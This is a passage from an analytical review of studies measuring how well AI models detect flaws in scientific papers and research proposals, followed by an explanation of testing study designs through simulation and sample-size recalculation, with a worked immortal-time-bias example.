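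On the second reading, models would also get credit for some planted errors because they would have raised the same objections anyway. We can correct for this as one corrects an exam for guessing. If a model flags an error that isn't there 29% of the time, a score of 96% becomes (0.96 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or about 94%. Гоменюк gives the lowest average score as 53%, which the same correction reduces to about 34%, not far above the human reviewers. The best models would still outscore people even with a high rate of false alarms, but the weakest model might not. This comparison doesn't correct the human score, although people raise unfounded objections too.

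Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms more directly, by using other models and automatic checks to examine the objections to papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with the checks rejecting 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

These percentages are not false rejection rates. With the short request, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 unaltered machine learning papers, or almost nine per paper. Of these, 12 (9%) were clearly false, but a reader still has to decide whether any of the objections is fatal. Rejecting every paper with an objection would mean rejecting nearly all sound papers, but an editor who got used to ignoring most objections might also ignore the one that mattered. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this problem when they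 offered their reviewing system to the public. Users disliked 283 comments, of which a model classified 109 as false alarms and another 49 as trivial.

### Better reviews and missed flaws

A direct comparison of reviews also favours the models. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 drafts that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that pays outside experts to review papers before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, first with the same guidelines as the experts, then with web search and instructions written for an AI. GPT-5.5 compared the AI reviews with 134 human ones, and former journal editors judged a sample of pairs. The AI reviews won on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

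Stopping early is a less likely explanation here. The service pays its experts well and tells them to read the whole paper and make suggestions throughout, so they should have had more reason to keep going than the BMJ's unpaid reviewers.

But a better-rated review may still have missed the flaw that matters most. King and Worthington planted no errors, so they had no list of what each review should have found. If both reviews of a draft missed the same fatal flaw, neither would lose points unless the judge noticed it. A review with twenty correct suggestions about the literature, figures and writing could also be rated above one whose single point was that the sample size didn't account for the clinics, even though only the second would save the study. The low rate of incorrect claims is good evidence about false alarms, but not about omissions.

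Litvak tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on 100 planted errors. With extended reasoning switched on, it found 52. The instructions and papers were different, so this doesn't directly measure what the winning reviews missed. But it does show that a model can write reviews that experts prefer to their colleagues' and still overlook many of a paper's faults.

King and Worthington also cite two recent comparisons of human and AI reviews, with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Neither comparison measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

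The two models in Alharbi's study gave every group of ICLR papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including the group that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. An author might find useful advice in the models' reviews, but an editor could not use their scores to keep out unsound work. Both models were old and found few of the planted errors, and newer ones may be stricter.

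### From finished papers to protocols

These experiments all used finished papers, which contain clues that a protocol lacks. In the Thai trial, the figures on schooling showed that the two places differed in more than the therapy. When a machine learning system predicts civil wars almost perfectly, a reader may suspect that information has leaked from the test data. A confidence interval as wide as PRINCIPLE's clearly shows that a trial was too small. Someone reviewing a protocol has to anticipate these problems from the plan alone.

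Some of the planted errors could not occur in a protocol, because a protocol has no results. These include conclusions that go beyond the results, which most of Baxt and colleagues' reviewers missed, and a result in the abstract that differs from the one in the main text. A high detection rate for these errors is therefore little evidence of how well a reviewer would check a plan. Biased randomisation, though, should be as visible in a protocol as in a paper, so the scores for separate kinds of error are more useful here than the totals. Nguyen and colleagues' 85.2% is the closest to a score for errors that a protocol could contain, but that category also includes misinterpreted results. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because these are hard to score, but they are among the most important things to check in a protocol.

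Omissions are a particular worry. In the clinic protocol, the researchers left out the similarity between patients of the same clinic, a flaw that resembles the errors all of Litvak's systems missed. A checklist such as SPIRIT helps when a whole item is absent, but the clinic protocol does have a sample size and a list of assumptions, so a reviewer would have to know that the list lacks an assumption it needs.

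Protocols are easier to review in at least one respect, because they have no exciting result to sway the reader. Registered reports rely on this. It is hard to say how far this makes up for the missing clues, because none of these experiments compared the same reviewers on a protocol and on the resulting paper. Ho and colleagues and Ebadian and colleagues tested models more directly, on proposals.

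## Whether AI models can judge a design before the study is run

Ho and colleagues gave models real machine learning proposals and asked whether each was sound. Ebadian and colleagues gave models a proposal and a copy made slightly worse, and asked which was sounder. In both tests, the models made far more mistakes than the best models did on the clinical trial reports in the previous section.

### Real proposals with the results removed

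To build the SoundnessBench benchmark, Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers give soundness a separate mark, on a scale that goes up to 4. The team kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and roughly agreed. It labelled a paper sound if its average soundness mark was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. This left 1,099 papers, of which 641 were sound and 458 unsound.

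Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experiment plan from each paper, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Other models split each extract into single claims and looked for support for them in the paper. The team discarded an extract if the paper supported fewer than 70% of its claims. This check catches details that Gemini invented, but not details that it left out. If an extract omitted the detail that made a study unsound, a model's approval of it would not show that the model had judged poorly.

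The ICLR reviewers had also read the results, which may have influenced their marks. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, the same information the models had. One researcher judged each proposal, without seeing the ICLR marks.

Each of the 12 models wrote a detailed justification and then rated the proposal "high" or "low". Under the standard prompt, it chose whichever label described the proposal better. Under a strict prompt, it had to choose "low" unless the plan gave clear evidence of rigour. The table shows some of the models' approval rates, compared with the ICLR marks.

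| Model | Unsound approved, standard prompt | Sound approved, standard prompt | Unsound approved, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
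| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt cut the average approval rate for unsound proposals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but it also cut the rate for sound proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well the models tell sound proposals from unsound ones, was 17.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16.3 under the strict one. The strict prompt therefore made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-5.4's gap fell from 39 points to zero because it rejected every proposal under the strict prompt.

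Some of the rejections counted as false under the strict prompt could be correct if the ICLR reviewers had been too generous. To check, Ho and colleagues looked only at papers that the conference had also chosen for a talk or a special mention. The models still rejected 61.3% of them on average, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

### What the researchers' own judgements add

Under the standard prompt, the models' average false approval rate on the 327 proposals was 64.8% measured against the 12 researchers' judgements and 65.3% measured against the ICLR marks. The two rates are close, so the models' leniency doesn't come from comparing them with reviewers who had seen the results.

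Measured against the ICLR reviewers' marks, the researchers separated sound proposals from unsound ones better than any of the models did. Ho and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it can be worked out from their published percentages, which fit only one set of counts. By the ICLR marks, 119 of the 327 proposals were sound and 208 unsound. The researchers called 86 sound and 241 unsound, and the two sources agreed on 260. The researchers therefore approved 69 of the 119 proposals that ICLR reviewers had found sound (58%) and 17 of the 208 that they had found unsound (8%), a gap of 50 percentage points. On the same proposals, the gap was 38 points for the best model by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard prompt, and 18 points for the average model.

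So a single expert who reads only the plan seems to do better than any of these models, but is far from infallible. The comparison may overstate the experts' ability, because they and the ICLR reviewers work in the same profession and may share tastes that have little to do with soundness. Ho and colleagues caution that the judgements do not establish how well people can do this task.

### What a gate with these error rates achieves

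Suppose again that 30 of 100 drafts are unsound, and that a model decides which ones go ahead. With the average rates under the standard prompt, it approves

0.918 × 70 + 0.740 × 30 ≈ 64.3 + 22.2 ≈ 86 drafts

and 22.2 of these, or 26%, are unsound. Without any gate the share would be 30%. The same calculation for the strict prompt and for two of the better results gives:

| Gate | Drafts approved | Unsound share of those approved | Sound drafts rejected |
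|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% | 0 |
| Average model, standard prompt | 86 | 26% | 6 |
| Average model, strict prompt | 31 | 19% | 45 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 63 | 17% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 55 | 15% | 24 |

A rejection under the strict prompt is very weak evidence that a draft is unsound. The average model rejects about 69 drafts, and 24 of them (35%) are unsound, compared with 30% of all drafts. Under the standard prompt, models reject fewer drafts, but 58% of those are unsound, so a rejection is more informative.

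With the strict prompt, the model rejects about 16 more unsound drafts than with the standard one, but also about 39 more sound ones, or 2.4 sound drafts for every unsound one. This could be worthwhile if the study is a trial with thousands of patients and a rejection only means that a person reads the draft again, but it would not be if each study took an afternoon on a computer.

These results depend on what share of drafts are unsound to begin with, and nobody knows that share for protocols written by models. If 60 of 100 drafts were unsound, 55% of those approved under the standard prompt would be unsound, as would 45% of those approved under the strict prompt.

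### Possible causes of the leniency

Models might have seen the papers or their public reviews during training. But when Ho and colleagues used only ICLR 2026 papers and models whose training had ended earlier, the false approval rate was 77.5%, slightly higher than before. Hiding method names changed the results by about one point.

In at least one model, this leniency does not seem to come from training on human approval, although such training can make a model agreeable, as described two sections earlier. Ho and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-35B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model rejected 19.0% of the unsound proposals before this training and 19.2% after it, so whatever makes it lenient was already present.

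Larger models were also more lenient. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of unsound proposals rejected fell from 31.0% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 19.2% for the 35-billion-parameter one. Ho and colleagues correctly conclude that size does not correct the bias. The larger model still approved too many unsound proposals, but it was better at telling them from sound ones. Approval of sound proposals rose from 71.8% to 92.8%, so the gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals grew from about 3 percentage points to 12.

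Access to earlier research did not help much either. ScholarEval, which searches the literature and scores proposals out of 10, approved every proposal it could assess when the pass mark was 5 or 6. With a pass mark of 8, it approved 73.3% of the sound proposals and 65.7% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues describe this as a more balanced result than either prompt gives, but the gap of 7.6 percentage points is smaller than the strict prompt's 16-point gap on the same proposals.

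Perhaps the most worrying result came from a rule based only on a proposal's length. It approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the unsound ones, a gap of 22 points. This gap is wider than the average model's, although the rule had a small advantage because the team set its cutoff using the same labelled proposals. Either the average model gains very little from reading the plan, or the ICLR marks partly reflect thoroughness, which a word count can pick up.

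The marks may reflect a proposal's novelty as well as its soundness. One proposal in the unsound group describes an audio model that learns from video during training but doesn't use it afterwards. The ICLR reviewers complained of a lack of novelty as well as unfair comparisons and missing experiments. The standard prompt also mixes the two, describing a "low" proposal partly as a "weak scientific contribution". A study that lacks novelty can still answer its question, so some of the 74% are probably not false approvals in the strict sense, but the share can't be estimated from these data. The researchers' own judgements reduce this worry but don't remove it.

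Ho and colleagues also tested whether a plan's content affects a model's verdict at all. In 100 sound proposals, they replaced the names of the datasets and metrics with names from another field, so that the experiments were unrelated to the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions. Any competent reader would find the altered plans implausible, so the test does not cover hidden flaws, but it does rule out the idea that the model approves whatever has the right format.

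### Pairs of proposals that differ by one flaw

Ebadian and colleagues' benchmark, Tampered ML, avoids the problem of uncertain marks by pairing each unsound design with a sounder version, which need not be perfect. The team took 981 papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up an experiment from each paper as a proposal, planned a flaw and edited it into a copy. Models then checked that the edit changed the experiment, that a reader could find the flaw without the original paper and that no odd wording gave it away. This produced 1,858 pairs, with a median edit of 2% of the text.

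A model sees two versions of a study design and picks the sounder one, then chooses again with the order reversed. It gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Fable 5 did about as well. Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although about 66% of its individual choices were right.

The difference arises because Opus 4.6 changed its choice in 871 of the 1,858 pairs when the order was reversed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 260 each. Models usually did better when the original came first. Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed version first affects how a model judges the original.

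A model with such an order effect may still recognize the flaw in a design, rather than just pick whichever design comes first. Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read 8,781 explanations from cases in which a model had chosen correctly in only one order. In 85.5% of them, the explanation named the planted flaw and gave the right reason why it mattered. For Opus 4.6 the figure was 92.0%. In these cases, the model correctly explained what was wrong with a design but preferred that design when the order was reversed.

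Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, also warn that free-form judgements of research ideas vary with style and position. They ranked four models by the quality of their proposals, using 1,200 comparisons, each made in both orders, and got the same ranking in all 10,000 random resamples of their data. Averages over many comparisons can evidently be stable even if a single judgement is not, but a researcher who asks about one protocol gets a single judgement.

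That researcher also has no second version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models score each proposal on its own three times, from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average. Opus 5 got 68.8% right. Guessing would get 50%, so the comparable figure is not the 77.9% but the 86% to 88% that the two best models reached when each order counted separately. All models did worse when scoring single proposals than when comparing pairs, by 4 to 19 points.

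Even 68.8% overstates how well the model would screen out flawed designs. If it gives the original 85 and the flawed copy 80, the pair counts as correct, but both would pass a cutoff of 70, the lowest score the instructions describe as sound.

The two benchmarks agree better than their headline figures suggest. Take one sound and one unsound proposal at random from SoundnessBench, and count half a point if the model gives both the same verdict. The expected score is then

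½ × (1 + share of sound approved − share of unsound approved)

For GPT-5.4 under the standard prompt, this is ½ × (1 + 0.746 − 0.354), or about 70%. Opus 4.6 under the strict prompt gets 69%, and the average model under the standard prompt gets 59%. The best results on single proposals are close to 70% in both benchmarks, although the models and the kinds of flaw differ.

### Whether the planted flaws are real

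The human checkers mentioned earlier accepted 166 of 210 planted flaws as real and serious, but they saw a disproportionate number of difficult pairs. To correct for this, Ebadian and colleagues grouped the pairs by how many of three strong models had solved them and weighted each group by its size in the benchmark. They estimate that 86% of all pairs in the benchmark are valid (95% confidence interval, 81% to 91%).

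Of the reviewed pairs that all three models got wrong, 34% were not clearly valid, compared with 7% of those that all three got right. Some of Opus 5's apparent mistakes are therefore probably defensible, and its score on valid pairs alone would be higher than 77.9%. However, Ebadian and colleagues call their scores optimistic as a guide to real oversight, because a real proposal can have several interacting flaws and comes without a matched copy.

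Before they learned which version was flawed, the checkers preferred the original in 59% of pairs, even though the software highlighted every difference. Ebadian and colleagues advise against treating this as a measure of human performance, because the sample was unusually hard and the checkers could answer "unclear". The result still suggests that many of the flaws are well hidden.

### Models that name a flaw and excuse it

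Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' wrong choices and found that it often identified the problem. One model wrote that the captions in the flawed design caused "a minor supervision leak" but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Others excused a flaw as common practice. When the designs were presented in one order, one model wrote that leaving out failed cases when computing a win rate "raises a red flag". When the order was reversed, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect of interest.

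Ho and colleagues saw the same thing with real proposals. The audio model in their unsound group was supposed to be more efficient than a full audiovisual model, but the plan did not measure efficiency. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but still approved the proposal. Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover efficiency measurements implicitly.

Another proposal, FreeLM, claimed that a small language model could handle many tasks without task-specific training, and compared it with much larger models that had not been trained on those tasks. But the small model had been trained on two of the datasets used to test it in the main experiment. This is clear from a later held-out experiment in the plan, which removes those two datasets and two others from the model's training. GPT-5.4 had concerns about fairness but decided that the proposal was closer to "high" than "low". Gemini 3.1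 Pro praised the held-out experiment as particularly strong and raised no objections.

Ho and colleagues suggest, based on a few examples, that models may use "high" to mean only that a plan is not fundamentally broken. If this hypothesis is right, part of the false approval rate reflects the standard the models apply. A better definition of an unsound design in the prompt might then help, though the strict prompt shows that simply demanding a higher standard does not.

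Ebadian and colleagues tested several ways to make models give more weight to a flaw, using 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had misjudged. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when they were told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and improved more when they were also told the kind of flaw, such as data leakage. Both models, especially Opus 4.7, also improved when the prompt did not mention a flaw but included three separate reviews of each design, with the objections sorted by severity. Combining all the aids gave Opus 4.7 its best result, but Gemini did no better than it had when told the kind of flaw.

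Part of the improvement may be due to chance. The team chose these pairs because models had failed on them, so some of the failures were probably bad luck that a second attempt would correct anyway. Chance can't explain why naming the kind of flaw helped more than saying that there was a flaw.

The most effective aid would be hard to use in practice, because someone who already knew that a protocol had data leakage would not need the model. Telling a model that a flaw exists does no harm in this test, because one of the two designs always has one. With a single design that may be sound, the same hint could lead the model to reject it wrongly, as the strict prompt did. Separate reviews avoid this drawback because they don't require knowing the answer.

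More time to reason also raised the scores of every model tested, though with diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting still matched or beat most of the other models at their highest, so extra reasoning time did not make up for using a weaker model.

### Why models did so much better on trial reports

Rust's team reported that the best model found 96% of the planted errors in old trial manuscripts and 99% in new ones. None of these experiments gave the same models the same texts under both procedures, so any explanation of the difference has to be inferred by comparing separate experiments.

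Models are more likely to catch a flaw when it is conspicuous. GPT-5.4 approved 1% of the proposals with mismatched datasets but 35% of those that ICLR reviewers had found unsound. This is direct evidence, but it comes from one model and one crude kind of fault. We don't know whether the 14 kinds of error in the trial reports are easier to see than the flaws in machine learning proposals. Human reviewers missed most of those errors, but they may have done so because they were tired or in a hurry, which would not affect a model.

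The tasks also differ in that Rust's team checked whether a review mentioned each error, while Ho and colleagues asked for a verdict. GPT-5.4's comment on the missing efficiency measures would have earned full credit in a planted-error experiment, but in SoundnessBench it was part of a false approval. By contrast, most of the BMJ's untrained human reviewers rejected a paper after finding few of its errors. The 8,781 explanations in Tampered ML are good evidence that models can identify a flaw and still prefer the design that has it. No one has tested how much of the gap between the trial reports and SoundnessBench is due to the difference in tasks. A simple test would be to ask Rust's models for a verdict on each manuscript as well as a list of errors.

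SoundnessBench's score takes false alarms into account, but the 96% reported by Rust's team does not. If SoundnessBench gave credit only for catching unsound proposals, GPT-5.4 under the strict prompt would score 100%, even though it also rejected every sound one. This difference in scoring explains little of the 96%, however, because Rust's team measured false alarms separately, and the best score remains high after correcting for them.

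Newer models do better on the same pairs in Tampered ML. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the score for both orders rose from 43% to 77.9%. The gain was much smaller when the models scored each proposal on its own. Opus 4.6 lost the least there, about 4 points, which puts it at roughly 62%, compared with 68.8% for Opus 5. A good part of the newer model's advantage comes from comparing two versions more consistently, which doesn't help when there is only one version to judge. Ho and colleagues' strongest models are a generation or more behind the Opus 5.5 that Rust's team used, and nobody has reported how Opus 5.5 does on SoundnessBench.

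The field may affect how well models find flaws, since clinical trials have strict conventions and machine learning has few, but no experiment has varied the field while keeping the kind of flaw and the instructions the same. Two results fit this explanation. GPT-5 located only 39.1% of the errors that Xi and colleagues planted in machine learning papers. In economic theory, Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers with known errors. According to his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. But Zubeldia and colleagues' best model found 81.1% of the errors planted in machine learning papers, more than their best system found in astrophysics.

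Guidance probably explains some of the other successes. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, all six models recognised the data leakage in a published paper on gesture recognition. They had been prompted to concentrate on the evaluation and determine whether the results were free of leakage, which is close to naming the kind of flaw in Tampered ML. The models could also see the results, including an accuracy of about 99% and nearly identical curves for the training and test data. Someone reading the protocol would have seen only the plan to split data from six people into 90% for training and 10% for testing.

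The conflicting results are compatible because a model can be good at listing a study's faults but bad at deciding whether they are fatal, particularly if the faults are subtle and the study has no results yet. Someone with a draft protocol will probably find the model's list of objections more useful than its verdict.

### Judging a design and writing one

Neither benchmark measures how often models put such flaws into their own designs. Ebadian and colleagues stress this, and cite earlier research in which models were sometimes better at producing good answers than at recognising them, and sometimes worse. A model may spot leakage in someone else's plan and still write it into its own. It may also judge designs badly but write mostly sound ones, for instance by keeping to standard designs.

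*rTaste* (2026) tested how well the same agents could propose experiments and judge them. Each agent read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, forecast whether each would reach a threshold fixed in advance, and ranked them. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. But a sound experiment can easily miss its threshold, so the study didn't test whether the agents could recognise an unsound design.

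A model's ability to judge designs affects the designs it produces whenever it writes several drafts and keeps the one it rates highest. Suppose 30% of its drafts are unsound, and it writes two and keeps the one it rates higher. Both are unsound in 9% of cases, and only one is sound in 42%. If the model picks the sound one 68.8% of the time, which is Opus 5's success rate with single proposals, it keeps the unsound one in a further 13% of all cases. The share of unsound designs falls from 30% to about 22%.

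Choosing the better of a model's two drafts assumes that their flaws are independent. If the model tends to overlook that patients of the same clinic resemble one another, it will probably make the same mistake in both sample sizes, and choosing between the drafts won't help.

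## Testing a design with simulated data and recalculation

Anyone who judges a protocol by reading it has to notice the flaw and then recognise that it matters. Models often do the first but not the second. Simulation is the most general of the tests that depend much less on a reader's judgement. Researchers generate data from an invented world in which they know the right answer, then check whether the planned analysis finds it. If a drug does nothing in the invented world but appears to save lives in the analysis, the design is faulty, even if the protocol reads well.

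### How to simulate a design

Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, divide a design into four parts: a model of how the world works, an inquiry (the question), a data strategy and an answer strategy (the analysis). Researchers who write all four as computer code can run the study before it takes place:

1. Write down a world, including what affects what, by how much, and where chance comes in.
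2. State the study's question as a number, such as the change in mortality that a drug causes, and work out its true value in that world.
3. Generate the records that the study would collect, following the protocol's rules for recruiting people, forming groups and measuring outcomes.
4. Run the protocol's own analysis on these records and save the estimate, the confidence interval and the p-value.
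5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000, with new random numbers.
6. Compare the saved results with the true value.
7. Change the world and start again. At least one of the worlds should be one in which the treatment does nothing.

Step 6 produces four measures of the design:

- bias = average estimate − true value
- power = share of runs with a significant result, in a world where the effect is real
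- false-positive rate = the same share, in a world with no effect
- coverage = share of runs in which the confidence interval contains the true value

A good design has a bias near zero, and its 95% intervals cover the true value about 95% of the time. Blair and colleagues don't list the false-positive rate separately, but they define power as the probability of rejecting the hypothesis of no effect, and when there is no effect, that probability is the false-positive rate.

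The measures vary a little by chance. If the true false-positive rate is 5%, a batch of 1,000 runs will usually give a rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. Chance could therefore explain a result of 6%, but 29%, the rate in the clinic trial when the analysis ignores clinics, is far too high.

A simulation can test much more of a design than an ordinary power calculation does. Blair and colleagues examined 30 design tools in 2017, mostly power calculators. Of these, 28 could calculate the power of a simple comparison between two groups, but none could calculate bias or coverage, because none let the user specify the quantity the study was meant to estimate. High power is worth little if the study is biased, since it may only mean that the study will reliably find the wrong answer.

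Blair and colleagues also simulated a published trial of community monitoring of health care in rural Uganda. In the published results, monitoring reduced child mortality and increased the weight of surviving infants. In the simulation, poor health made infants both lighter and more likely to die. Monitoring saved some of the weakest infants, who then lowered the average weight in the monitored areas, so the trial's analysis underestimated the effect on weight. But the estimates that were statistically significant exaggerated the true effect, on average by a factor of two for mortality and four for weight. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show how a simulation can reveal a problem that arises only because one outcome, survival, affects who can be measured for another, weight.

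### A useless drug that appears to save lives

Suppose a protocol follows 1,000 patients for 12 months to test whether a drug prevents deaths. The drug becomes available at month 6. The researchers count anyone who fills a prescription for it then as treated and everyone else as untreated, and compare the two groups' mortality over the whole 12 months.

To test this design, we can simulate patients for whom the drug does nothing. Each month, 2% of the surviving patients die. Half of those alive at month 6 fill the prescription, regardless of their health. The true relative risk (the mortality of treated patients divided by that of untreated patients) is therefore 1.

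This world is so simple that we can work out the average result without a computer. The number of patients alive at month 6 is

1,000 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 886

so about 114 have died. Of the survivors, 443 fill the prescription and 443 don't. In the next six months, 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, of each group die, which is about 51 people per group. The protocol then counts the patients like this (the percentages use unrounded numbers):

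| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 443 | 557 |
| Deaths before month 6 | 0 | 114 |
| Deaths from month 6 to month 12 | 51 | 51 |
| Mortality over 12 months | 11.4% | 29.6% |

The relative risk is 11.4/29.6, or about 0.39, so a useless drug appears to prevent 61% of deaths. All 114 early deaths are counted in the untreated group, because patients had to survive the first six months to fill the prescription that classified them as treated.

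Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time, and the resulting error immortal time bias. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines immortal time as a span of follow-up in which the outcome could not occur because of how the researchers defined exposure to the treatment. Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias* traces the earliest recorded example to 1972, when Gail found the bias in a study of heart transplants. Recipients in that study had to live long enough to receive a heart.

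The four measures show that the design is flawed. The true difference in mortality is zero, but the average estimate is −18.2 percentage points, a bias of −18.2 points. Because the standard error is only about 2.5 points, almost every run would give a significant result, so the false-positive rate would be near 100% and the coverage near zero. Recruiting 10,000 patients would narrow the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

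The design can make even a harmful drug look beneficial. Suppose the drug doubles the monthly death rate of those who take it from 2% to 4%. The treated group's mortality rises to 1 − 0.96⁶, or 21.7%, which is still lower than the untreated group's 29.6%, so the researchers would report that the drug prevents about a quarter of deaths.

The repair is to start both groups' follow-up at month 6, when the researchers can tell who is treated. The 114 patients who have already died drop out of the comparison:

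| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients alive at month 6 | 443 | 443 |
| Deaths from month 6 to month 12 | 51 | 51 |
| Mortality over these six months | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The relative risk is now 1.00, the bias is zero, the false-positive rate is back to about 5%, and coverage is back to about 95%. However, the repaired study tests only whether the drug helps patients who have already survived for six months. It is also rather small, with about 86% power if the drug halves deaths over the following six months, but only about 29% if it cuts them by a quarter. The original design hid this weakness because it almost always produced a significant result.

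Starting both groups at a fixed later date is called a landmark analysis. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* also lists analyses that keep the early months but count them as untreated time for everyone, including patients who later fill the prescription. This works in the simulated data, where the untreated time contains 165 deaths in 8,236 patient-months and the treated time contains 51 in 2,528, so both rates are 2.0% a month.

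But a simple comparison of rates, such as a basic Poisson regression, assumes that the death rate stays the same over time. Suppose instead that 3% of patients die each month before month 6 and 1% afterwards, as might happen after a serious operation. The untreated time includes the dangerous early months and the treated time doesn't, so the monthly death rate is 2.4% in untreated time and 1.0% in treated time. The useless drug now appears to reduce the death rate by 58%, even though the researchers have classified all the time correctly. The landmark analysis still gives the right answer in this world. The two repairs would have seemed equally good if they had been tested only in the first world.

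Morita, Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control*, simulated the same kind of mistake with random data. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated 10,000 patients and a treatment with no effect, then estimated the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in two groups. When they followed both groups from the date of entry, the treatment looked strongly protective. When they followed treated patients from the start of treatment but untreated patients from entry, it still looked protective, especially if many people switched to the treatment. The hazard ratio was close to 1 only when they matched the two groups' starting dates.

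The second method is only a partial fix. It removes the immortal time from the treated group, but in the prescription example it would still leave all 114 early deaths in the untreated group. The monthly death rates would be 2.0% for the treated and about 3.0% for the untreated, a ratio of 0.68.

Morita and colleagues then applied all three methods to Japanese patients taking statins, some of whom also took a fibrate, another drug for blood fats. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the hazard ratio for heart attacks and strokes was 0.83 when both groups were followed from entry and 1.18 when their starting dates were matched. The first result would suggest that adding a fibrate prevents these events, and the second that it causes them. Neither 95% confidence interval includes 1. Randomised trials found no significant difference, though they included only patients with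 diabetes. The 1.18 may therefore reflect remaining confounding, which matching the dates does not remove.

Experienced researchers have made this mistake in influential fields. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a study of 22,620 patients in Ontario who had been hospitalized with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The study followed patients from discharge and counted them as users if they filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days. The steroids appeared to reduce deaths by 29%. As in the prescription example, the early deaths were mostly counted among the non-users, but the immortal time was shorter and varied between patients, so some of the reduction could still be real.

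### Recalculating the sample size

A much quicker test is to recalculate the result from the numbers in a protocol's sample size section. The checklist in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* includes the main outcome, the significance level, the power, the target difference and the ratio of group sizes. It also includes the expected proportion in each group for a yes-or-no outcome, or the standard deviation for a continuous one. A trial that randomises groups of people also needs the intracluster correlation.

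Many published calculations fail this test. A 2009 study by Charles and colleagues recalculated the sample sizes in 157 articles, and in 47 of them (30%) the result differed from the reported size by more than 10%. *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials*, which cites that study, examined eye disease trials. Only 24 of them gave all the necessary inputs, and only 10 of those 24 recalculations came within two people per group of the reported size.

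Protocols have the same gaps. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite two reviews of trial protocols from 2016, in which 99% gave a sample size but only 57% and 78% gave the assumed outcome values used to calculate it. They also note that protocols seldom state the extra inputs that less common designs need, such as the intracluster correlation.

A political science experiment shows what a recalculation can reveal. The researchers behind *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They assumed that other information about the participants would explain half of the variation in the outcome (R² = 0.50). For two groups of equal size, the usual formula gives

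people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 − R²)/0.15² ≈ 467

which is close to the 500 that the researchers chose after 10,000 simulations. Their calculation therefore holds up, but the formula also shows how much depends on R². If the other information explained nothing, they would need about 933 people per group, and 500 would give a power of about 66%. The researchers are frank about the target difference, saying that they had no scientific justification for it beyond regarding it as the smallest effect of interest.

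Recalculation catches arithmetic errors and missing inputs. It doesn't show whether the inputs are realistic or whether the formula suits the design. The clinic trial would pass unless the person recalculating it knew the correlation was a required input.

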